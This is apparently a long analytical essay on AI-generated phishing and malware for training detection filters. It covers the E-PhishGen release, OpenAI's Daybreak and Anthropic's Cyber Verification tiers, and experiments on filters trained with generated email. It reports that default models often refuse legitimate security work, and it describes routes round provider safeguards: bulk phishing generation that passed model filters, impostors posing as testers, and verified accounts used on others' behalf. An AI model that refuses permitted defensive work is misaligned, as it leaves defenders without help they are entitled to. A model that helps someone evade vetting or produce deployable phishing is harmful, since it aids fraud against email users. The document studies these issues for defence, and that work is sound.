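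It is uncertain how much of the loss was due to safeguards. Kulal and colleagues do not say how many emails they rejected because of a model's safeguards and how many because the writing was simply bad. Nor did they test a model without safeguards for comparison. They ran Llama 3, an open-weight model, on their own computer, but its safety training is part of the model.

Another project from the same year had much less trouble. Pajola and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the ChatGPT model in the other study, to write both phishing and legitimate emails. They planned 18,000 emails and obtained 16,616, or 92%, and they attribute the losses to errors such as badly formatted output. This figure is not comparable with 88 out of 300, because they did not discard unconvincing emails. Still, OpenAI's safeguards did not stop them from obtaining about 8,000 phishing emails. That makes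 it harder to argue that safeguards prevent this kind of research, but it also suggests that they would have been a weak barrier to a criminal using the same model.

### The open release of E-PhishGen

Pajola and colleagues published their generator, E-PhishGen, along with the emails it had produced. The program has a language model invent companies and employees, and then write legitimate and phishing emails addressed to those employees. Because the recipients are fictional, anyone can share the emails without exposing private mail. The researchers published everything partly because they had found that few earlier studies of phishing filters released their code, which made the results difficult to reproduce or compare.

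They also think the generator could do what a fixed collection of emails cannot. When a new phishing tactic appears, a company could describe it to the generator and produce training examples at once. It could also produce examples in languages that existing collections cover poorly.

Pajola and colleagues accept that criminals could use parts of E-PhishGen, but judge that "the risk is minimal". They think publication would not make matters worse, because real attackers already know that language models can write phishing emails in large numbers. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway.

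A critic could point to the same paper's section on dual use, where the researchers write that an attacker could feed the program facts about a real organisation to produce tailored emails, and that this would lower the expertise needed for a sophisticated attack. Knowing that this is possible is different from having a program that does it, so their reassurance is convincing about skilled criminals, who could build a similar program themselves, but less so about beginners, who would gain most from a finished one. The emails' quality adds to the concern, since participants in a user study rated them more convincing than the phishing in three older collections.

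The provider of the underlying model can still limit some misuse. OpenAI could refuse requests from someone running E-PhishGen on GPT-4o-mini, or close their account. It would have no such control over someone running it on an open-weight model.

The critic might propose publishing the emails but giving the generator only to researchers who ask for it. Other groups could still compare their filters on the same test set, but a company facing a new tactic would have to wait for approval, and someone would have to decide which applicants to trust.

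## The case for verified access, and how well it separates defenders from attackers

Supporters of verified access share the antivirus industry's worry that some attacks are too dangerous to make for just anyone who asks, but they also agree with Bianco that refusals waste defenders' time. They want AI providers to keep strict safeguards for the public and loosen them for people who have shown who they are and what work they do. A provider can check a passport or a company registration before the first request arrives, whereas a model can't check a typed claim of authorisation. The student defenders who made such claims were refused more often.

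OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind for security professionals, designed mainly for finding software flaws, investigating break-ins and testing networks. It is less clear whether defenders may also use them to generate phishing emails or malware for a detector.

### Differential access

In June 2025, policy researchers proposed differential access, a strategy of giving defenders better access than attackers to AI models with advanced cybersecurity skills. Its supporters complain that developers tend to ask how criminals might misuse a capability without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone only delays attackers, who can use open-weight models, steal a better one or build their own.

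The proposal has three levels. Under "promote access", the developer offers lower-risk capabilities to everyone, perhaps even releasing the model's weights, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them. Under "manage access", the developer checks customers' identities and controls which capabilities each one can use. Under "deny by default", only a few closely vetted defenders get the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a user the attacking power of a state. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments would have them.

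A developer chooses a level of access by weighing the model's abilities against the defender's. It estimates what the model can do now and what others could make it do by training it further or connecting it to tools. It sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software. Then it rates possible defenders on whether they can use the model securely and how much society depends on them. Defenders need a higher rating to use a more powerful model.

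These ratings favour large organisations. In one example, security companies, infrastructure operators and software suppliers would get access to a high-risk system, but small businesses would not. The organisations with access would have to protect the rest. A government could even keep a very capable model to itself, run simulated attacks for other organisations and share only the findings.

The same reasoning would put different kinds of synthetic attack at different levels of access. Where open-weight models already match a capability, the proposal leans towards promoting access, because a restriction would stop few attackers. Ordinary phishing emails plausibly meet that condition. Working malware built to evade a particular detector is much more likely to need managed access. OpenAI and Anthropic instead sort users by the kind of security work they do, and deal with phishing mostly under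 separate fraud rules.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started its verified-access programme in February 2026, alongside a model that could work on programming tasks for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to attack it. Individuals who verified their identity could have looser safeguards, and research teams could ask to join a smaller group with more permissive models. Approved users were still barred from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

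In April the company widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to examine compiled programs without their source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

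The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack tests and advanced research into software flaws. When OpenAI introduced the tiers in August, individuals and organisations could apply for either one. Red is now open only to organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals.

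OpenAI requires an individual who wants Blue to be at least 18, pay for a subscription, pass an identity check and register a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. The account can also have other secure sign-in methods. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work and the systems they want to use the model on. Approval is not automatic, and customers cannot buy it as part of a contract.

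Blue reduces refusals only on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, needs a further approval even with Red. Approval has no effect until users switch the programme on.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the tiers differ in how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or combining several flaws into one attack.

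| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For these requests, the identity check open to individuals makes almost no difference. Blue removes the automatic filters around the model, but the model is still trained to refuse. The test covered only advanced offensive work, so Blue may help much more with malware analysis. The company also wrote the test to show what Red adds.

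One of its published examples asks for code to bypass the protection on data stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to answer, while the other three refused. A professional tester might want such code, and so would a thief. The request doesn't show which of them is asking, so Red has to rely almost entirely on vetting to tell them apart.

Both tiers are for internal use on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. OpenAI forbids reselling access or passing it on to customers. Approval does not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. An organisation with this arrangement can still use GPT-6 Cyber, but must first set up separate safety processing.

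### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic was at first more restrictive with its strongest models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos only to a group of organisations that secure critical software. In June 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A separate Cyber Verification Program offered vetted professionals looser safeguards on less capable models.

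Since October, Anthropic has also offered Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, in three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Verification therefore matters more to Claude users than it would if those models refused less. The table summarises the tiers from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

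| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, checking suspected flaws | Authorised attack tests, imitating known attackers, developing offensive tools and exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
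| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work, and an organisation must also attest that it protects its accounts, for instance by replacing API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

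Red Team Access requires evidence that outsiders can check. A security firm might show an accreditation as a tester or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either can show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. Companies' own testing teams have to confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

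No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The earlier, single-level version of the programme specifically banned developing ransomware code. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed this among activities with little or no defensive use and kept it blocked even for approved users, so a company could not have used the programme to generate new ransomware for training a detector.

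Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. Retention is awkward for anyone who wants to base synthetic phishing on real messages, because Anthropic would store the private mail for a time.

As with OpenAI, approval covers only work on the organisation's own code, products and systems, and services for customers need a separate approval.

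### Where generated training data fits

Detection engineering means building and tuning the rules and programs that detect attacks. Malware analysis means finding out what an existing malicious program does. Both companies list these activities in their lower tiers, but neither mentions synthetic attack data. A developer applying for access could argue that detection engineering includes making training examples, but cannot be sure the companies would agree.

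Working malware for a training set looks more like the offensive tool development that Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access. If Anthropic sees it that way, an independent researcher can't make it with Claude. OpenAI's launch announcement prohibited malware creation and made no exception for detector training. The current rules for Daybreak instead forbid compromising a system, including by dual-use work that has a malicious purpose or lacks permission. Malware that never leaves a company's own isolated machines might be allowed under that wording.

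It is harder to tell whether verified access covers phishing, because both companies' usage policies still apply to verified users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists creating or distributing malware under its rules on compromising computers, which exempt authorised security research. Its rules on fraud also cover malware, along with phishing and social engineering, but state no exemption for research. They also forbid helping to generate spam. The verification programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards and does not change the usage policy.

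Read literally, then, the rules don't allow a verified defender to have Claude write a phishing email, even to train a filter. A more lenient reading is possible, because the fraud rule forbids generating content "for" phishing, and an email that nobody will send to a victim is arguably not for phishing. The exempted section also covers gaining unauthorised access through social engineering, so an employer that authorises a phishing test of its own staff seems to have some protection. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding a sentence about research data.

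OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation, but do not name phishing. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners after considering the proposed use and its safeguards. The only example given concerns national security agencies. A university group that wanted to generate phishing emails could ask for an exception, but would have little idea whether OpenAI would grant it.

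Permission to generate an attack may not include permission to train on it. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation. This wording covers a phishing filter that learns from examples, because such a filter is an AI model. It applies even though the filter doesn't copy Claude's abilities, which the policy gives as an example of prohibited training.

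OpenAI has a narrower rule, in force since November 20, 2026, that bars users from training models intended as alternatives to, or substitutes for, its own models or services. A small filter inside a university's mail system is hard to describe as a substitute for GPT-6. The rule might cover a large model that a company sells for investigating suspicious messages, because OpenAI sells tools for investigating security alerts.

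| What the defender wants to do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse existing malware | Listed under Defense Access | Listed under Daybreak Blue |
| Generate working malware for training | Not listed; closest to Red Team Access | Not listed; prohibited at the programme's launch |
| Generate phishing or spam for training | Fraud rules forbid both, with no stated research exception | Fraud rules forbid scams and spam; exceptions possible |
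| Train a detector on the results | Needs prior authorisation | Permitted unless the detector is meant to replace an OpenAI model or service |

If a project like E-PhishGen ran on Claude instead of GPT-4o-mini, it would on the literal reading need two permissions, one to write the phishing emails and another to train a filter on them. Passing the identity check would provide neither. The providers have verified people for other work and have not said whether this work is included, so verified access as it exists only partly tests the view that verified defenders should generate attacks.

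### Impostors and borrowed accounts

An identity check can establish who someone is, but not what they will do with a model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had posed as defensive testers, the kind of lie that worried Linder and colleagues.

Verification does make it harder to pose as a defender. An impostor needs a document that matches a face, or a company that matches a public register, and can lose the use of either when the provider discovers the abuse. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently and usually rejects a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. A criminal could still start a real testing firm, hire certified staff and wait a year. A foreign intelligence service could afford to do that, but an ordinary phishing gang would probably download an open-weight model instead.

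The check is weakest against attackers who tell the truth about who they are. A criminal with no record can have a valid passport, and a security analyst with a genuine job may also be making money from crime. Some of the requirements for the higher tiers, such as background checks on staff, are meant to address this problem, but Anthropic has the organisation itself attest that it meets them.

Someone who fails the check can also try to use an account that has passed it. Both companies forbid resale and make stolen access harder to use. Individual Daybreak accounts don't accept passwords, so a thief can't sign in with a stolen one. An API key that expires after seven days gives a buyer at most a week of access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These measures work well against theft but less well against an account holder who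 runs requests on the buyer's behalf.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is the most exposed to misuse because it has no default limit on users, whereas Anthropic limits the upper tiers to 75 and 25 users. On Team plans, Defense Access covers everyone in the organisation, whether or not they work in security. This is convenient for a small firm, but it means Anthropic gives access to people it has never checked.

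Both providers cite monitoring as the safeguard that continues after approval. Monitoring can be quite informative for network attacks. For example, if an agent starts probing a bank's servers for a firm that has no contract with the bank, the activity itself shows misuse. Monitoring is much less informative for phishing text, because a filter developer and a phisher want the same emails, and the provider can't see what they do with them afterwards.

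Even the volume of requests is a poor way to tell attackers from defenders. Pajola and colleagues planned 18,000 emails for a legitimate dataset, and a monitor strict enough to stop a bulk phisher would have stopped them too, unless the provider already knew about the project. The provider would do better to approve a described project with an agreed number of emails than to approve a person, since it could then notice when the requests departed from the plan.

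Revocation has a similar gap, because it does not recover what the model has already written. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a policy violation, and this ends an attack that still needs the model. But a phisher who loses an account after a week keeps that week's emails and can go on sending them for as long as they fool people.

### Who gets left out

Neither company restricts its programme to large firms. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers on a paid plan can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue. This reasonably answers the complaint that verified access helps only the rich, at least for the kinds of work these tiers cover.

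Verified access works less well for anyone who wants to generate attacks. By OpenAI's figures, the lower tier completes only one in fifty advanced requests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve offensive work for organisations. A doctoral student studying malware detectors would need a university willing to apply, meet the security requirements and name a testing team. Many academic groups have no such team because they study detectors rather than how to break into networks. The evidence Anthropic requests, such as certificates in attack testing or a redacted client report, is also poorly suited to their work.

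Researchers outside the United States face additional uncertainty. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for rejecting an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or a government could force the organisation to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible concerns about malware, but they depend as much on where an applicant works as on what the applicant has done.

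A government can also overrule the provider. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic suspended Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all its Glasswing partners on June 12, 2026. By June 27 the US government had told the company that it could restore Mythos 5 to a defined set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* later listed the lifting of export controls on the model among its announcements. The partners had already passed the company's vetting but still lost access for about two weeks. A security team that depends on verified access may suddenly need another model, as Hugging Face did.

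### Companies as gatekeepers

For decades, security companies competed on staff, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that access to models had become another advantage, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders have it. The antivirus industry also kept people out, by refusing to hire anyone who had written viruses, but it could not stop them from writing more.

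OpenAI answered this charge in April, writing that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely on clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and to automate access decisions over time so that fewer of them depend on somebody's judgement.

Automated identity checks limit favouritism, but they can only establish simple facts, such as whether a document is genuine. They can't judge whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, which OpenAI now lists among the factors it considers. The tiers that unlock the most also rely most on human review, so the objective part of the system decides only who gets the smaller benefits.

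Applicants also have few ways to challenge a decision. If an individual fails verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting mistakes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and recommends that they send stronger evidence. It also helps applicants by publishing what evidence it wants.

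OpenAI also has a commercial conflict of interest. It sells security tools under the Daybreak name, while other security companies apply to the same programme for access to its models. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has turned down a competitor for that reason, but an outsider would struggle to find out because the company does not explain individual refusals.

### What is known about mistakes

A verification programme classifies applicants much as a spam filter classifies emails. It can approve an attacker or turn away a defender, and the base-rate problem applies to it too. The real figures are unknown, but suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them, 100, are attackers. The provider catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants.

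| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 9,405 | 495 |
| Attackers | 10 | 90 |

Only about one approved user in 940 is an attacker, but about 85% of the people the provider rejects are honest. Stricter checks would admit fewer than the current ten attackers but reject more defenders. Whether ten is too many depends on what they can do with the access. If it helps them write slightly better phishing emails, they add little to the phishing that already exists, but they could do serious damage with new malware that detectors miss.

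The companies have acknowledged both kinds of error but have not given numbers. Anthropic wrote of its earlier programme that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. It offered an appeal form for both problems. The current programme has a similar warning about blocked work, which matches the complaints InternetUA reported.

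OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts it affected, and apologised. The users, defenders among them, had to apply again without a guarantee of approval. The company does not say how many accounts were involved, how long the fault lasted, or whether anyone misused one of them. The fault may have let in people who should have failed, or it may only have left honest users' checks incomplete.

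Outside reporting adds only a general impression. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Those refusals help to explain why people apply for verified access, but the article did not cover rejected applications, so it doesn't show how well the programmes choose among applicants.

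Neither company's guidance for applicants gives the number of applications, approvals and rejections, or breaks them down by country or size of organisation. Such figures would show whether small and foreign applicants are rejected more often, but not whether the rejections were justified. The share of appeals that succeed would give a rough minimum for wrongful rejections. The number of approved accounts that a provider later closes for abuse would give a rough minimum for wrongful approvals, but it would leave out every attacker the provider's monitoring failed to detect. This is a particular problem for phishing text, which gives the monitoring so little evidence of abuse.

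An independent auditor could learn more about how well verification separates defenders from attackers by submitting honest and false test applications and counting the errors. Banks and airports test their own checks in much the same way. For synthetic attack data, the providers would first need to decide which applications they should approve.

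## Whether generated messages improve spam and phishing filters

Whether AI providers should let defenders generate phishing emails depends partly on how much those emails would improve filters. Researchers report an improvement in most experiments with generated training data, but they have usually measured it on other generated emails. Spam researchers tried to anticipate spammers long before language models existed, and two of their best-known methods did not require new attacks.

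### Anticipating spammers without writing spam

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. They started with naive Bayes, a simple filter that scores a message by adding up the evidence from its features, such as the words it contains:

score(x) = log [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) ÷ P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

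Here x is the message, xᵢ is one of its features, and P(xᵢ | spam) is the probability of finding that feature in spam. A word that is more common in spam than in legitimate mail raises the score. The filter flags any message whose score is above a cut-off.

A spammer who knows how the filter works can change a message's features until its score drops below the cut-off. Each change involves some loss, for instance because it makes an advertisement less persuasive. The spammer does best by choosing the changes that get the message through with the smallest total loss, as long as that loss is less than the delivered message earns.

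The filter's designers can do the same calculation. For each incoming message x′, their improved filter works out which original spam messages such a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_new(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The improved filter treats a message that scores just below the old cut-off as more suspicious, because a spammer who made as few changes as possible would produce a message with such a score. In experiments with simulated spammers, it did far better than ordinary naive Bayes. But it relied on the strong assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and probabilities, and that the spammer did not expect the filter to adapt. Dalvi and colleagues worked entirely with features, so they never had to write a persuasive message.

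Around 2010, much spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that ran the same spam program. The program filled in a template, so its messages had different names, subject lines and links but the same underlying structure. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) ran captured spam programs in a controlled environment and collected the messages. Their software compared the messages to find which text stayed fixed and what could fill each gap, then built a search pattern that would match any message made from the template.

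The patterns matched new spam from the same botnets and wrongly flagged almost no legitimate mail, which makes sense because an ordinary email is very unlikely to contain so much of a template's fixed text in the right order.

Botnet Judo trained filters on messages generated by the criminals' own spam program. These were real attacks rather than imitations, and collecting them gave criminals nothing new. However, the method needs a captured copy of the program and covers only campaigns that have already begun. It would also work less well if the program used a language model to write each message afresh, because the messages would share much less fixed text.

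Defenders can use a language model to generate phishing emails before a campaign begins, but criminals may not send anything like them.

### Old collections and misleading scores

Pajola and colleagues narrowed 562 papers to 100, read those in full, and found that the vast majority used some of the same eight old public email collections. According to Toth and colleagues, SpamAssassin dates from 2003, Enron from 2004 and CEAS from 2008. One SpamAssassin message advertises a holiday and a Pentium PC. The collections are also entirely in English, and some label ordinary spam as phishing.

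Filters do extremely well on these collections when researchers train and test them on the same one, but they can do much worse on a different one. Pajola and colleagues trained six types of filter on one collection at a time and tested them on eight, which came from only six sources because Enron and Ling each appeared in two versions. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each word a weight, had an F1 score of 0.98 when they trained and tested it on CEAS. The same filter scored 0.27 on one version of Ling, slightly below the 0.28 it would have scored by flagging every email.

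The F1 score of DistilBERT, a small language model that processes the whole text, fell less. After training on a collection called TREC, its score was 0.14 lower on average on the other collections. The duplicate collections make some of these average drops look smaller than they should. Logistic regression trained on one version of Enron lost about 0.29 on average across the other seven collections, but 0.34 when the second version of Enron was left out.

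Training on several collections helped a simple neural network classify email from a new one. Trained on seven collections, it scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on the eighth, although when one version of Enron or Ling was held out, the training data still included the other version. Its average score on the kinds of email it had trained on fell from 0.98 to 0.92. The extra variety in this experiment came from real email, so a study of generated email would need to show that it helps more than real email from another source.

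The cross-tests also show how easily an F1 score can mislead. Chataut, one of the newer collections, was released in 2024, and about 80% of its emails are labelled phishing. The table compares logistic regression trained on Chataut with a filter that flags every email. The last row uses the English emails from E-PhishLLM, the dataset Pajola and colleagues generated.

| Test emails | Share labelled phishing | F1 if every email is flagged | F1 of filter trained on Chataut |
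|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 56% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Enron (first version) | 47% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| TREC | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SpamAssassin | 29% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ling (first version) | 16% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| E-PhishLLM (English) | 52% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The match is so close that the trained filter must have been flagging nearly everything, so its score depended on how much phishing each test contained rather than on any ability to recognise it. Pajola and colleagues still single out Chataut as the training collection that gave the highest scores on their generated emails.

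### What the E-PhishGen emails tested

To build E-PhishLLM, Pajola and colleagues used E-PhishGen to generate 360 fictional companies with five employees each, then five legitimate and five phishing emails for every employee. Of the 16,616 usable emails, 11,502 are in English, and nearly all the rest are in Italian or German. The researchers used the English emails only for testing.

Filters trained on a single old collection had F1 scores between 0 and 0.73 on these emails. Training on all eight collections together did not raise any filter above 0.75. Flagging every email would score 0.69, so none of these filters would have been much use.

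Language models that had received no training for the task did much better. Of the 14 that Pajola and colleagues tested, all of them now old, 12 scored at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 0.95. A defender may therefore gain more from using a language model as the filter than from using one to write training examples. The main argument for smaller filters is cost, since a large provider has to check billions of messages a day.

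The old filters could have failed even if the phishing was not unusually deceptive. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the legitimate emails, and routine messages between employees of invented companies may have differed just as much from the 2004 mail used to train a filter. Toth and colleagues also point out that E-PhishLLM lacks the full link addresses and attachment names that a working filter can check.

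Pajola and colleagues asked 30 people to each rate 20 phishing emails from 1 to 5 for how convincing, well written and realistic they were. Five came from E-PhishLLM and five from each of three older collections. The average ratings were 3.41 for E-PhishLLM, 2.65 for Nazario, 1.57 for SpamAssassin and 1.45 for Enron.

These ratings show that the generated emails were better than the old ones, but the participants saw no recent phishing for comparison. They also knew that every email was supposed to be phishing. The SpamAssassin and Enron emails may have been rated poorly partly because much of their "phishing" is really spam, which was never meant to pass for a message from a bank or employer.

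E-PhishLLM is a useful test because it revealed weaknesses in filters that had looked nearly perfect. Pajola and colleagues suggest also training filters on such emails, but they did not try it.

### Two early training experiments

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Cyber Threats*, built a system called the Phishing Evolution Network. They trained a generator, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, against a second model that tried to tell its emails from real ones. As each model improved, the other's task became harder. They then sorted the generated phishing emails by topic and fed them back into the system for another round. The generator produced about 2,000 emails in each of two rounds.

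They tested three filters on existing email before and after retraining them on the generated phishing. The accuracy of the best one, based on the language model RoBERTa, rose from 0.54 to 0.91. The gain is large partly because the starting accuracy was suspiciously low. In Pajola and colleagues' tests, the closely related DistilBERT scored at least 0.98 on held-out email from the collection it had trained on. RoBERTa should have done much better than 0.54 if its original training had suited the test.

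Chen and colleagues do not report retraining another copy of the filter on the same amount of real email, which they would have needed to do to show that the generated phishing was responsible. They had trained the generator on public collections, so its emails may have carried over information about the kind of email in the test.

The quality check could also work against the system's purpose. It kept a generated email only if two existing phishing detectors both flagged it. This removes failed attempts, but it also removes any convincing phishing emails that those detectors would miss, which are the examples a filter most needs.

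Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rewrite old phishing emails and sent them to accounts protected by commercial filters. In a test of 1,200 emails, half of them legitimate, Gmail's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the originals to 88.0% on the most difficult rewrites, and Proofpoint's fell from 96.2% to 88.6%. The published recall figures are less reliable because the table behind them probably has two columns swapped. It shows the same number of phishing emails correctly flagged after the rewriting but fewer legitimate emails correctly passed, although only the phishing emails had changed.

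The researchers then trained three simple filters on both old and rewritten emails. Accuracy on rewritten phishing was 10 to 13 percentage points higher than with training on old emails alone, and the best filter reached 94.4%. This shows that a filter can learn to recognise a kind of rewriting if it is trained on examples.

However, Afane and colleagues report testing the retrained filters only on rewritten phishing, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. They give no false-positive rates for the retrained filters, so the gain could have come partly from flagging more email of every kind. They also report no test of these filters on phishing that criminals wrote with AI.

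### Newer experiments that include real email

Al-Ajlan, Almelaifi and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative comparison in *Enhancing Phishing Email Detection Using DeepSeek-Generated Synthetic Data and DistilBERT Classification Models*. They collected about 82,000 emails from six public collections and set aside 15% for testing. They then used DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, to generate two sets of 20,000 emails, each half phishing and half legitimate. For one set, they gave the model a pair of examples to imitate, and for the other, they first trained it further on the public emails.

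A DistilBERT filter trained only on the original emails scored 0.96 on the original test emails. Adding either set of generated emails to the training data lowered the score to 0.95. A filter trained only on generated emails scored 0.48 with one set and 0.64 with the other.

Al-Ajlan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that generated data "significantly improves phishing email detection". Their gains appear when the test includes generated emails. Adding generated training data raised the score from 0.89 to 0.93 on a mixture of original emails and imitations of the examples, and from 0.91 to 0.92 on a mixture of original emails and emails from the further-trained model.

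The filter seems to have learned to handle emails like those from DeepSeek with little loss of performance on the original emails. This would matter if attackers sent similar emails, but the experiment doesn't show that real AI-written phishing resembles DeepSeek's. The original emails can't show this either, because most of them are older than modern language models.

The results for the two generated sets also show that testing a filter on the same kind of data it was trained on can be misleading. Al-Ajlan and colleagues found that the emails imitating examples were more repetitive. A filter trained on them scored higher than the other filter on held-out emails from the same set (0.86 against 0.81) but much lower on original emails (0.48 against 0.64). The repetition probably made the generated test easier while teaching the filter less about other phishing.

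In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) used paid models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to paraphrase and personalise emails. They trained filters on either real or generated email and tested them on both. The table gives the accuracy of four filters, from a tiny neural network to a language model with about 1.8 billion parameters.

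| Filter | Trained and tested on real email | Trained on generated, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a tiny neural network | 87.0% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| The researchers' own compact filter | 97.6% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | 99.2% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 99.3% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

Generated email was a poor substitute for real email with every filter. DeepSeek-R1 Distill, one of the stronger filters, made about eight times as many mistakes, with its error rate rising from 0.7% to 5.8%.

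Filters trained on generated email also failed in different ways. The tiny network caught only 45% of real phishing. The compact filter caught 98%, but its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of legitimate emails. When trained on real email, it wrongly flagged about 2%. A company that looked only at the compact filter's recall would have thought the generated data worked very well.

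Eskandarian and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of real and generated emails. With mixed training, the tiny network's accuracy rose to 92.0%, and the stronger filters reached nearly 99%. But they tested these filters only on mixed emails, so it is unclear how much performance on real email improved. The mixed training set was also twice as large, and almost any additional relevant data could have helped the weaker filters.

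Neither of these studies, nor the two 2024 studies, tested a filter on real attacks that arrived after its training data. Al-Ajlan and colleagues split their emails at random, as did Eskandarian and colleagues. The four studies therefore leave open whether generated attacks prepare a filter for future phishing, which is the main claim made for them.

### Shortcuts in generated email

The Android detector that learned to tell app stores apart is an example of shortcut learning. A filter trained on generated email could take many similar shortcuts.

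The generator's writing style is the most obvious feature that a filter could learn from generated messages. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, three of the researchers tried to tell human-written phishing emails from generated ones, and they mistook about 75% of the generated emails for human work. But three detectors trained on generated phishing could tell it from human phishing with 99% accuracy. A filter may therefore detect a style that people miss, and if it learned to flag that style, it would also flag legitimate emails from people who use AI to help them write.

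Generating legitimate emails as well makes this shortcut less useful, but only if the same model writes both kinds. In March 2026, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui published *PhishLLM*, a study of 9,159 generated Japanese emails. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on 20 real phishing emails. According to the published counts, the fine-tuned models wrote 5,570 emails, the same as the number of phishing emails in the dataset, and the original models wrote 3,589, the same as the number of legitimate emails. A filter could apparently have labelled every email correctly just by recognising whether a fine-tuned or an original model had written it.

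Many of the emails also ended with a notice that they were simulated, which the models added because of how the researchers worded their requests. Meléndez and colleagues kept these notices, reasoning that criminals who send bulk email may not edit it carefully. A filter could simply learn to look for the notice. The best accuracy they report, 95.0%, comes from testing on the same generated emails, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would detect real Japanese phishing.

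Al-Ajlan and colleagues created a similar risk in one of their two sets by training one copy of DeepSeek to write phishing emails and another to write legitimate ones.

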